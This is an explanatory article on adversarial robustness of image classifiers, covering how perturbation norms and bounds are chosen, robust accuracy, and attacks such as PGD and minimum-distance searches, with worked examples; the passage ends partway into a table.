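# Choosing the distance metric and the bound in adversarial robustness

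## How the size of a perturbation is constrained

Adversarial robustness is a property of machine-learning models, most often classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier is robust at a given input if its answer stays correct when someone deliberately alters that input a little. Testing this requires defining "a little" with a metric, which gives the distance between the original and altered inputs, and a bound, which is the largest distance the attacker may use. The same model can pass under one metric and bound and fail badly under another.

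People attacked classifiers this way before deep learning. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, trace the practice to 2004, when researchers crafted emails to slip past spam filters. In an early case with photographs, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, classified correctly, and computed a small change to each that made the network classify it as an ostrich. The altered pictures look like the originals, so the researchers magnified the differences tenfold to show them in print. The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Below, x is the original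 input, x* is the altered input, and δ is the difference between them, called the perturbation.

The damage a perturbation does depends on its direction as well as its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the combined effect of many small changes. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every input by α in the direction that its weight favours, the sum changes by α·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With enough pixels, shifts too small to see can change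 the output greatly, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

### Why the attacker needs a limit

An attacker free to change anything could swap the picture for another one, as Jordan and colleagues point out. A classifier would then be right to give a different answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey square. A classifier has only one answer for that square, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues raised this against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a bound of 0.7, a result that reflects a weak attack.

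The limits on an attacker must also rule out attacks that don't perturb the input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that an unconstrained attacker might flip bits in the network's weights or tamper with the data on its way in. They also give a reason for stating limits that is unrelated to security, which is that a claim of robustness without them is either trivially false or impossible to refute.

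### Three constraints

Most papers on attacks write down their own version of the limit. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a common form for them. Given a model f and an input x, the attacker looks for an x* that satisfies three conditions:

1. Admissibility: x* ∈ X̃, where X̃ is the set of altered inputs that count as possible at all.
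2. Distance: D(μ(x, x*), α), where μ assigns a number to the pair of inputs and D is a test on that number. Usually the test is just μ(x, x*) ≤ α.
3. Target behaviour: A(x, x*, β), which holds if the alteration changes what the model does by at least β.

If some x* meets all three conditions, the model has failed at x. For a photograph, the admissible set might be all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the distance might be the largest change to any single pixel, and the target behaviour might be any answer other than the original. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer, such as "ostrich", which is harder to achieve.

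The function μ and the number α are separate choices, and Dreossi and colleagues prescribe neither. They let μ be a distance, a risk or a divergence, so it need not even be a metric in the mathematician's sense. Most of the attacks they survey use a norm, a standard measure of the length of δ, but some do not. One averages the distance between the two images over a range of transformations such as rotations. Another lets the attacker change the brightness of the whole picture, and a few measure distance between the scenes that the pictures show. (The line between the first two conditions is partly a matter of taste. One can express "only brightness may change" as a restriction on X̃ or as an unusual distance test.)

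Leaving α open lets an engineer hold μ fixed, vary α, and ask the same question at each value. The ball of inputs within distance α of x contains every smaller ball around x, so an adversarial example at one bound remains one at all larger bounds.

How much a bound α restricts an attacker depends on the distance metric μ. Suppose α = 1 and the input is an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If μ is the largest change to any pixel, the bound permits every possible image, since no pixel can change by more than 1. If μ is Euclidean distance, the same bound permits one pixel to go from black to white, or all 784 to change by about 0.036 each.

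### Minimising the distance or maximising the harm

Two early formulations fit the common form but differ in which number the attacker optimises. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the shortest perturbation that produces it. In the three-part form, x* must have pixel values in [0, 1], the Euclidean length of δ must be at most α, and f(x*) must equal the chosen label. The attacker makes α as small as possible. The result is a distance for each input, which can be averaged over many inputs. On MNIST, the average distortion that reduced a model's accuracy on its training images to zero was 0.058 for one small neural network and 0.14 for a heavily regularised linear classifier. The linear classifier was harder to fool, but it also misclassified a fifth of ordinary test images.

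Mądry and colleagues fixed the ball and looked for the worst point inside it. Their central quantity is

ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, and L for the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of permitted perturbations, defined as those that change no pixel by more than α. Dreossi and colleagues recast the problem as a distance condition with α fixed and a target condition L ≥ β, where the attacker makes β as large as possible. Their version lets the perturbed input x + δ be any vector of real numbers, so read literally it allows pixels darker than black.

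The ball of size α around x contains a misclassified input exactly when the minimum distance for x is α or less. The minimum distances for all test inputs therefore show how the model performs at every bound, whereas a search inside a fixed ball shows this only for that bound. As Carlini and colleagues stress, finding either optimum exactly is usually intractable, so in practice both numbers are approximations.

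High loss also doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. With ten classes, the answer is always wrong when the loss is above ln 10 ≈ 2.30, always right when it is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and can be either in between.

### The assumption about labels

Whichever quantity the attacker optimises, an attack needs a rule for which answers count as wrong. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three such rules in the literature. They compare the model's answer at the altered input x* with its answer at the original input x, with the true label of x, or with the true label of x*. The last comparison is the one we care about, but researchers rarely use it because the altered inputs are usually unlabelled, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*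 (2019) explains.

So researchers apply the label of x to everything in the ball. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", and Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption truth proximity. If it holds, the second and third tests agree, and if the model was also right about x, all three do. If it fails, some points in the ball belong to a different class from x, and the score wrongly counts correct predictions on those points as errors and predictions of x's class as successes.

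How safe the assumption is depends on μ and α. For very small bounds, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because an 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the full range, a classifier shouldn't respond to smaller changes when classes are well separated. For MNIST they used a much larger bound, 0.25, reasoning that each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink" and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. That reasoning is specific to MNIST and doesn't transfer to other datasets. Even on digits, the assumption isn't safe at every size, since Mądry and colleagues remarked that some of the larger perturbations they tried could confuse a person.

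Distance is a proxy. The attacker must leave the input's true class unchanged, and keeping the distance small is a convenient way to arrange this for images. In malware detection, Carlini and colleagues observe, the altered program can differ from the original by any amount, as long as it still works as malware.

### One input or all of them

The three conditions concern a single x. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, call the resulting property local robustness. With T(x) for the set of answers that the attacker wants and Δ for the set of perturbations under consideration, it reads:

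[ μ(δ) < α and δ ∈ Δ ] ⇒ f(x + δ) ∉ T(x)

Global robustness means that the same condition holds at every x. Seshia and colleagues also define it over pairs of inputs, requiring the model's outputs to be similar whenever two inputs are close together. They point out that a single run of the model, consisting of one input and its output, is enough to show a violation at a fixed x, whereas the property over all inputs requires comparing pairs of runs.

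Taken literally, global robustness is much too strong a requirement. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows this with a toy classifier that takes one number as input. The classifier was trained on five points, with 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1, and it switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.695. At α = 0.1, it is locally robust at 0.4 but not at 0.7, since moving down to 0.6 changes the answer. It is not globally robust for any positive α, because two inputs on opposite sides of the switching point can always be closer together than α.

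This holds beyond the toy example. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) note that no classifier can be locally robust at every point unless it is entirely degenerate. If a classifier gives two inputs different answers, its answer must change somewhere on the line between them. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile. That seems right for a certificate meant to cover every possible input, but a proof about one particular photograph is not meant to do that.

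Two papers weaken the global property so that a useful model can satisfy it. Leino and colleagues let the model decline to answer, but require a strip of refusals at least α wide between any two classes, ideally where real data never falls. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead exempts inputs that the model classifies with low confidence, and computes the lowest confidence cutoff for which the guarantee holds on the rest.

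### Robust accuracy

Most experiments settle for something between one input and all of them. They test the local property at each item of a test set and count. Robust accuracy at α is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation:

RA(α) = share of pairs (x, y) such that f(x*) = y for all admissible x* with μ(x, x*) ≤ α

At α = 0, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall or stay level as α grows. If we treat the five points of the toy classifier as a test set, its robust accuracy is 100% at α = 0, 80% at 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 20% at 0.4. Some of the loss at the two largest values of α is unavoidable, because the points 0.4 and 0.7 belong to different classes and lie only 0.3 apart. Each is inside the other's ball, so no classifier could be robustly correct at both. Leino and colleagues prove more generally that if a model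 is locally robust at two points and classifies them differently, the points must be more than 2α apart. No classifier can therefore score 100% on this test set once α reaches 0.15.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the definition requires the model to be right on every perturbation within the bound. Random trials are close to useless because they rarely find rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs one time in a billion. Researchers therefore run attacks, which search for perturbations that cause errors, and report how many inputs the model still classifies correctly. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, that was right on 87.3% of unaltered test images. With the bound at eight grey levels per pixel, the same network's accuracy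 was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Its true robust accuracy at that bound is therefore at most 45.8%, and a better attack could show it to be lower.

### Units and symbols

From here on, pixel values run from 0 to 1. An 8-bit image has 255 steps between black and white, so a bound of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets each pixel change by up to eight grey levels. Papers use different scales, sometimes within the same paper. Mądry and colleagues write the bound as 0.3 for MNIST and as 8 for CIFAR-10, but the 8 is on a scale of 0 to 255. The MNIST bound, at about 76 grey levels, is therefore nearly ten times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate their attack on a photograph with a bound of 0.007, which they say corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after their network converts it to its own number range. On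 a scale of 0 to 1, that step would be about 0.004.

Szegedy and colleagues report MNIST distortions as root-mean-square changes per pixel. Multiplying by 28, the square root of the number of pixels in an MNIST image, gives the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so their distortion of 0.058 corresponds to a length of 1.6.

From here on, α is the bound and η is the step size, the distance an attack moves in one iteration. Most machine-learning papers write ε for the bound, and attack papers often use α for the step size, so a value of α copied from one paper into another can be wrong by a large factor.

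| Source | Letter for the bound | Letters with another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dreossi and colleagues | α | β is the threshold for the target behaviour |
| Seshia and colleagues | β | |
| Mądry and colleagues | ε | α is the step size |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | ε | η is the perturbation; α is a weight in the training loss |

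## What each norm counts as a small change

Most attacks and defences for images measure the perturbation δ in one of four ways. A colour image is a list of numbers, three for every pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32×32 picture of the kind in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of them. With d for the length of the list and δᵢ for the change to its i-th value, the four measures are:

- L0, the number of values that change at all: the count of i with δᵢ ≠ 0
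- L1, the total change: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|
- L2, the Euclidean length: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- L∞, the largest single change: max |δᵢ|

L1, L2 and L∞ belong to one family:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1

As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, and L∞ is the limit. L0 isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm but leaves the number of changed values the same. L0 also counts a shift of one grey level the same as a jump from black to white. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, find it too strict a measure of sparsity because it counts changes too small to see.

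### The shape of each ball

For an image with only two values, the L∞ ball is a square, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L1 ball is a square rotated so that its corners lie on the axes. The L0 ball of size 1 is a cross, because the attacker may change either value but not both, and only the range of pixel values limits how far. With d values, the L∞ ball is a cube with 2ᵈ corners, where every value has changed by the full α. The L1 ball has only 2d corners, where a single value has changed by the whole bound.

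The drawing makes the corners of the L∞ ball look much closer to the centre than they are in high dimensions. A corner of a square is only 1.4 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side, but a corner of a cube in 3,072 dimensions is 55 times as far out as the middle of a face. An L∞ ball with α = 8/255 therefore reaches a Euclidean distance of 1.74 at its corners, but only 0.031 in any direction that changes a single value.

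Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, point out that only L2 stays the same when one rotates the axes. The other measures depend on the coordinates used to represent the image, and the usual L0, L1 and L∞ bounds use pixels. Brightening a grey picture evenly, for instance, changes every pixel but only one spatial-frequency coefficient.

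### One example in all four

One way to change a 32×32 colour image is to brighten every value by 8/255 (assuming none is already too close to the maximum). Another is to turn one black pixel white, which changes three values by 1 each.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

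In L2 the two are practically equal. An L∞ bound of 8/255 permits the brightening but rules out the white pixel, which is about 32 times too large. An L1 bound of 12 does the opposite. It leaves room for four white pixels, but an even brightening could add only 12/3,072 to each value, or about one grey level. (If we count pixels instead of values, L0 is 1 for the white pixel and 1,024 for the brightening, so an L0 bound needs to say which it counts.)

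The norms differ in how they weigh the size of changes against their number. In L1, changing one value by 1 counts the same as changing ten values by 0.1, while in L2 it counts the same as changing a hundred values by 0.1. L∞ measures only the largest change, regardless of how many values change. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that under L∞ a change to the top left pixel is the same size as an equal change to every pixel, although the two look quite different to a person.

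### Inequalities between the norms

Knowing the size of a perturbation in one norm limits its size in the others:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂

Equality holds on the left when only one value changes, and on the right when every value changes by the same amount. Brightening the image changes every value by 0.0314, so equality holds on the right. Since √3,072 is about 55.4, the change has an L2 length of 55.4 × 0.0314 = 1.74 and an L1 length of 55.4 × 1.74 = 96.4.

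*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these inequalities to extend proofs about L2 perturbations to L1 and L∞. The step is valid, but the resulting guarantee can be much weaker. If √d is 55.4, a model that is robust throughout an L2 ball of radius 0.5 is guaranteed to be robust to L∞ perturbations of up to 0.5/55.4, or 2.3/255. To cover the usual 8/255 in this way, it would have to withstand every L2 perturbation up to 1.74. The gap is wider on a 224×224 colour image, where √d is 388, and this matters when people convert certified radii from one norm to another.

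L0 does not fit into this chain because, without a limit on pixel values, changing a single value can produce a perturbation of any L2 length. If values must stay between 0 and 1, changing k of them produces an L2 length of at most √k.

### Why an L2 bound depends on resolution

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 bound of 0.5 allows a root-mean-square change of 0.5/√3,072 per value, or 2.3 grey levels. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a bound of 3.0 allows a change of 2.0 grey levels. The second bound is slightly stricter per value, even though it is six times as large.

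The larger image has 49 times as many values. To keep the average change per value the same, the L2 bound must grow by a factor of 7 and the L1 bound by a factor of 49, while the L∞ bound needs no adjustment. One practical advantage of L∞ is that a bound of 8/255 allows the same maximum change per value at any resolution.

Tanay and Griffin measured how image size affects the L2 perturbation needed to fool a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. They enlarged the MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of unaltered digits. Raising the error rate to 99% took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was nearly equal, at 0.16 and 0.155, and the altered digits look much the same at both sizes.

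### The distance to a linear boundary

The norm also determines which perturbation is most damaging. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is its list of weights, and chooses a class by the sign of the score. To reach the boundary between the classes, an attacker needs a perturbation δ that brings the score to zero, so w·δ = −f(x).

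Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with exponent q is the dual of the norm with exponent p. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. Any δ that reaches the boundary must therefore have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. Some δ achieves exactly that length, so

distance to the boundary in Lp = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

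Franceschi and colleagues prove this by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary. The L∞ cube touches at a corner, which means that every value moves by the same amount, each in the direction that its weight dictates. The L1 ball also touches at a corner, but there the whole change goes into the value with the largest weight. With weights (3, 4) and a score of 1:

| Norm | Dual norm of the weights | Distance | Shortest perturbation |
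|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 0.25 | (0, −0.25) |
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.20 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.143 | (−0.143, −0.143) |

Each of these perturbations lowers the score by exactly 1. For values of p in between, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a formula, which it credits to Melachrinoudis (1997), in which each value changes in proportion to |wᵢ|^(q−1). At p = 1.5, q is 3, so the two changes are in the ratio 9 to 16 and the distance is 0.222. As p rises, the changes become more even and less concentrated on the values with large weights.

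A classifier with weights (5, 0) and the same score has a distance of 0.20 in all three norms. The classifier with weights (3, 4) is more robust than this one in L1, equally robust in L2 and less robust in L∞, so which is more robust depends on the norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compared 30 defences and found that a high rank under one norm does not imply a high rank under the others. Tanay and Griffin thought the choice of norm mattered little in practice, except for setting the direction of an attack, but that view is hard to maintain when comparing defences.

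### From linear models to networks

A neural network's boundary is curved, but over a small enough region we can treat it as flat. The gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input value, then replaces w. Under an L∞ bound, the largest change in the score is approximately α times the L1 norm of the gradient. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses this product to set the scale of its L∞ measurements.

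Goodfellow and colleagues built an attack on the same principle, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss, which leads to a corner of the L∞ cube. For logistic regression, a linear model, this corner is exactly the worst point in the cube. With α = 0.25, the attack raised such a model's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. That perturbation can have an L2 length of up to 7, whereas Tanay and Griffin reached the same error rate on the same pair of digits with a length of 4.6. They used a different type of linear classifier, but the direction also matters, because they moved along the weights themselves, which is the efficient direction in L2.

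An attack can satisfy an L∞ bound while using little of the change it allows. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked small MNIST networks in two ways at the same L∞ bound of 8/255. The sign method reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 66.1%. Shrinking the gradient until its largest entry equalled the bound reduced accuracy only to 83.8%. Only the largest entries of the shrunken gradient come near the bound, so its average L1 length was 2.5, compared with 14.3 for the sign method. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that equal bounds can amount to tests of unequal difficulty. That is true of the attacks, but both perturbations lie in the same ball, so the networks' robust accuracy there is at most 66.1%, and the 83.8% reflects a weak attack.

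### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many small changes can be extended to the other bounds using the dual norm. If all d weights have the same size m, an attacker with bound α can move the score by α·m·d under L∞, but by only α·m·√d under L2 and α·m under L1.

If a linear model has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, an attacker can shift its output by up to 0.96 under an L∞ bound of 8/255, 0.28 under an L2 bound of 0.5, and 0.12 under an L1 bound of 12. Adding inputs helps the L∞ attacker most, because each new input can change by the full bound, whereas under L1 the changes to all inputs combined must stay within the bound.

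The changes must be coordinated. If the attacker moves each value by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by α·m·√d, or 0.017. This is 1/55 of the shift from coordinated changes of the same size.

Franceschi and colleagues calculated that, for a linear classifier with typical weights and any p above 1, random noise must be about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the answer with a small fixed probability (1.5% in their main experiments). Their formula closely matched measurements on a linear MNIST classifier and on VGG-19, a deep network for photographs. It also predicted that coarse rounding of pixel values would do little harm, and VGG-19 kept its answer for most photographs when each value was reduced to 3 bits, or eight levels. The √d factor depends on the weights being spread across many pixels. If a classifier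 uses only one pixel, random L∞ noise is about as dangerous as a deliberate attack, because there are no changes to coordinate across pixels.

Tanay and Griffin argue that having many inputs isn't enough to make a linear model easy to fool, because the score also grows with the number of inputs, d. If the pixels and weights keep the same distribution as d increases, the score and the attacker's shift both grow in proportion to d, so their ratio doesn't change. Their experiment with enlarged images of digits supports this, since fooling the classifier took at least as large a change per pixel when the images had 51 times as many pixels.

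They also constructed a linear problem in 10,000 dimensions that has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, and the shortest L2 path to its boundary turns the right half grey. A person would also place that image between the two classes. The objection that dimension and linearity are not enough by themselves seems arithmetically right to me. But it doesn't change the comparison between norms or the factor of √d between coordinated and random changes.

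### How p affects sparsity and smoothness

Researchers usually set p to 1, 2 or ∞ without testing other values. Duhme and colleagues tried values from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, using four datasets and nine image classifiers, of which five were convolutional networks and four were transformers. They attacked ordinary versions of each classifier and versions they had trained on attacked images.

Such a comparison needs a rule for matching bounds, because the same numerical bound allows different amounts of change at different p. For each model, dataset and p, Duhme and colleagues chose the bound at which the attack cut accuracy to a third of its normal value. For example, if a model is right on 90% of clean images, they would use the bound that reduces this to 30%. All the attacks are then about equally effective, so differences in their shape are easier to attribute to p. The rule can't be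 used to compare the accuracy of different models under attack, because it sets that accuracy in advance.

They measured sparsity in two ways. One is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, applied here to the sizes of the changes. The other is the Hoyer measure:

(√d − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

By the inequalities above, the ratio of L1 to L2 lies between 1 and √d, so the measure runs from 0 for perfectly even changes to 1 for a change to a single value. The brightened image scores 0 and the white pixel 0.99. To measure smoothness, they checked how little a perturbation changes when blurred or stripped of fine detail, and how well each pixel can be predicted from its neighbours.

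Smoothness rose with p and levelled off near 1.4. Sparsity fell overall as p rose, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but it peaked near 1.3. For the models trained on attacked images, sparsity was highest at that peak. Duhme and colleagues put the best compromise between smoothness and sparsity at p values of 1.3 to 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers were mostly 1.4 to 1.5 and varied more.

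The peak is odd if one expects L1 to give the sparsest attacks, as it does for a linear model. Some of the irregularity near p = 1 comes from the software, because the attack at p = 1 uses a different algorithm from the one used at 1.01 and above. The paper is inconsistent about which algorithm gives sparser results. The "best" p also depends on how the measures are scaled. The researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so a small difference in one can count as much as a large difference in another. They also did not ask people whether a sparse, smooth perturbation is harder to see. There is a good case here that p = 1 and p = 2 are conventions, but I would not adopt 1.3 as a new standard based on this study.

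### Whether L1 attacks need large changes

An L1 bound permits large changes to a few values but doesn't require them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much L1 attacks depend on such changes by capping the change to any single value. They kept the L1 bound fixed at 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 20 for ImageNet, whose images are larger, and tightened the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255. For each of the 18 combinations of three attacks and six ordinary classifiers, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors.

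A cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any value was enough in all 18 cases. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while the largest change to any value fell by 80%. Effective support rose by 177%. This measure, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², roughly counts the values that account for most of the perturbation, and is 3,072 for the brightened image and 3 for the white pixel. On ImageNet, one attack on the ResNet-50 network succeeded on 89% of images without a cap and on 85% with a cap of 4/255.

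The linear example suggests why a cap can weaken an attack so little. With weights (3, 4), an L1 bound of 0.25 and no cap, the attacker puts the whole change into the second value and lowers the score by 1. With a cap of 0.125 on each value, the attacker has to split the change equally, and the score still falls by 0.875. The cap makes little difference whenever many other weights are nearly as large as the largest.

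To check that the capped attacks weren't simply making smaller changes overall, Shirian and colleagues also reran the uncapped attack on each image with the same L1 length as the capped attack. On ResNet-50, the cap lowered the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the effective support from 215 values to 1,770. Even the capped attack relied on only about 1% of the image's 150,528 values, so it was still sparse by most standards.

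The cap has to apply while the attack is searching. When the researchers trimmed finished perturbations to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, one attack's success rate fell to 3.8%, compared with 92% when it searched under the cap from the start. The large changes in a finished perturbation matter, but an attack that can't use them usually finds another perturbation that works.

These percentages compare each attack with its own uncapped run, which was not always strong. Against a transformer on ImageNet, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some that worked. At the tighter cap chosen for that case, the attack's success rate was 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate observed.

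Models trained to resist attacks gave mixed results. Attacks on one model trained against L1 perturbations could still be capped at 32/255 with little loss of success. On two models trained against L∞ perturbations, the stronger of the two attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. This fits the geometry, since L∞ training targets small changes spread over many values, which gives an L1 attacker more reason to concentrate changes on a few. The weaker attack kept all of its success on the ImageNet model under a cap of 4/255, but it fooled that model on only 6% of images even without a cap.

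## Measuring robustness at one bound and across many

After choosing a norm and a bound, researchers measure robust accuracy by searching the ball around each test input for an input that the model misclassifies. Most use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues ran for seven and twenty steps against their CIFAR-10 network.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD extends the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step as large as the bound. PGD takes many smaller steps of size η and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow a loss surface that bends. One iteration has three parts:

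1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current x* and step in the direction that raises the loss. Under L∞ the step is η·sign(g). Under L2 it is η·g/‖g‖₂, which has length η.
2. Project the perturbation δ back into the ball if the step has taken it outside.
3. Clip the altered image so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

Projecting means moving to the nearest point of the ball, so the formula depends on the norm:

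L∞: replace each δᵢ by max(−α, min(δᵢ, α))

L2: replace δ by δ · min(1, α/‖δ‖₂)

The L∞ projection clips each value separately, while the L2 projection scales the whole perturbation down without changing its direction. With α = 0.5, a perturbation of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.5, 0.5) under L∞ and (0.3, 0.4) under L2.

Suppose the L∞ bound is 8 grey levels, the step size is 3, and the gradient always favours brighter pixels. A pixel that starts at 100 goes to 103, then 106, then 108, because the projection trims 109. A pixel that starts at 250 goes to 253, then 255, because clipping keeps it at the maximum value. Clipping never pushes a perturbation out of the ball, because the original value is in range and clipping can only bring the altered value closer to it. But under an L1 or L2 bound, clipping can leave the perturbation smaller than the bound allows if part of it falls on pixels that have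 no room to change in that direction. For this reason, the L1 attack in *Adversarial Frontiers* projects directly onto the part of the ball that contains valid images.

PGD usually tries to maximise the cross-entropy loss, which can be high even when the model is right. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered versions of one image, both within an L∞ bound of 8/255. In the first, the correct class had a probability of 30.3% and no other class exceeded 20.2%, so the model was still right. In the second, the correct class had 34.7% and a wrong class had 57.5%, so the model was wrong. The loss was higher for the first image (1.196 against 1.057), so an attack that maximises the loss would select it over the one that fools the model.

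Liu and colleagues instead propose maximising the gap in probability between the most probable wrong class and the correct one. They found that optimising this gap directly tends to get stuck, so their attack first lowers the probability of the correct class and then, in later stages, lowers those of other competing classes so that the probability of one wrong class can rise.

### Searching for the minimum distance

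PGD looks for a mistake at one bound. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes one:

minimise μ(x, x*) over valid images x* such that f(x*) ≠ y

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) describes finding the smallest adversarial perturbation as harder than searching at a fixed bound, because the attacker has to cross the model's decision boundary while staying as close as possible to the original input x.

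Penalty methods combine the two aims in a single quantity. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, describe the attack of Szegedy and colleagues as minimising

loss(f(x + δ), t) + c·‖δ‖

where t is a wrong label, the loss is small when the model answers t, and c sets the price of distance. If c is too high, the cheapest choice is to stay near x and fail. If it is too low, the attack may succeed with a larger perturbation than it needs.

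The right penalty weight c on the perturbation's length depends on the model. Take the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a score of 1, and let the loss equal the score while it is positive and zero otherwise. A perturbation of L2 length 1 can lower the score by at most 5. The best perturbation therefore goes exactly to the boundary, 0.20 away, when c is below 5, and is zero when c is above 5. Multiplying the classifier's weights and score by ten changes no classification or distance, but raises the threshold for c to 50. Rony and colleagues report that in real networks the best penalty weight varies by orders of magnitude between inputs and between models. Penalty attacks therefore tend to be run many times with different penalty weights, which makes them slow.

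Rony and colleagues adjust the weight during the attack instead. Their method, ALMA, puts more weight on misclassification while the model still classifies the input correctly and less once it is wrong. The weight tended to fluctuate, so they smoothed it with a moving average. On one MNIST digit, smoothing reduced the final L2 length of the perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

Other attacks exploit the geometry of a particular norm. At each iteration, DeepFool replaces the model with a linear approximation, for which the distance to the boundary has a simple formula. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) shrinks the norm ball after a success and expands it after a failure, so the search settles near the boundary. These methods are fast, but a penalty attack is easier to adapt to other distances, including ones designed to match human vision.

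### The robustness curve

With a minimum distance for every test input, one can draw the whole robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy at every bound α. The curve's height at α is the share of test inputs whose minimum distance exceeds α. An input that the model gets wrong without any perturbation has a distance of zero.

Suppose models A and B both classify five test images correctly. The minimum L∞ distances, in units of 1/255, are 2, 9, 9, 10 and 11 for model A and 5, 6, 7, 20 and 24 for model B.

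| Bound (in 1/255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
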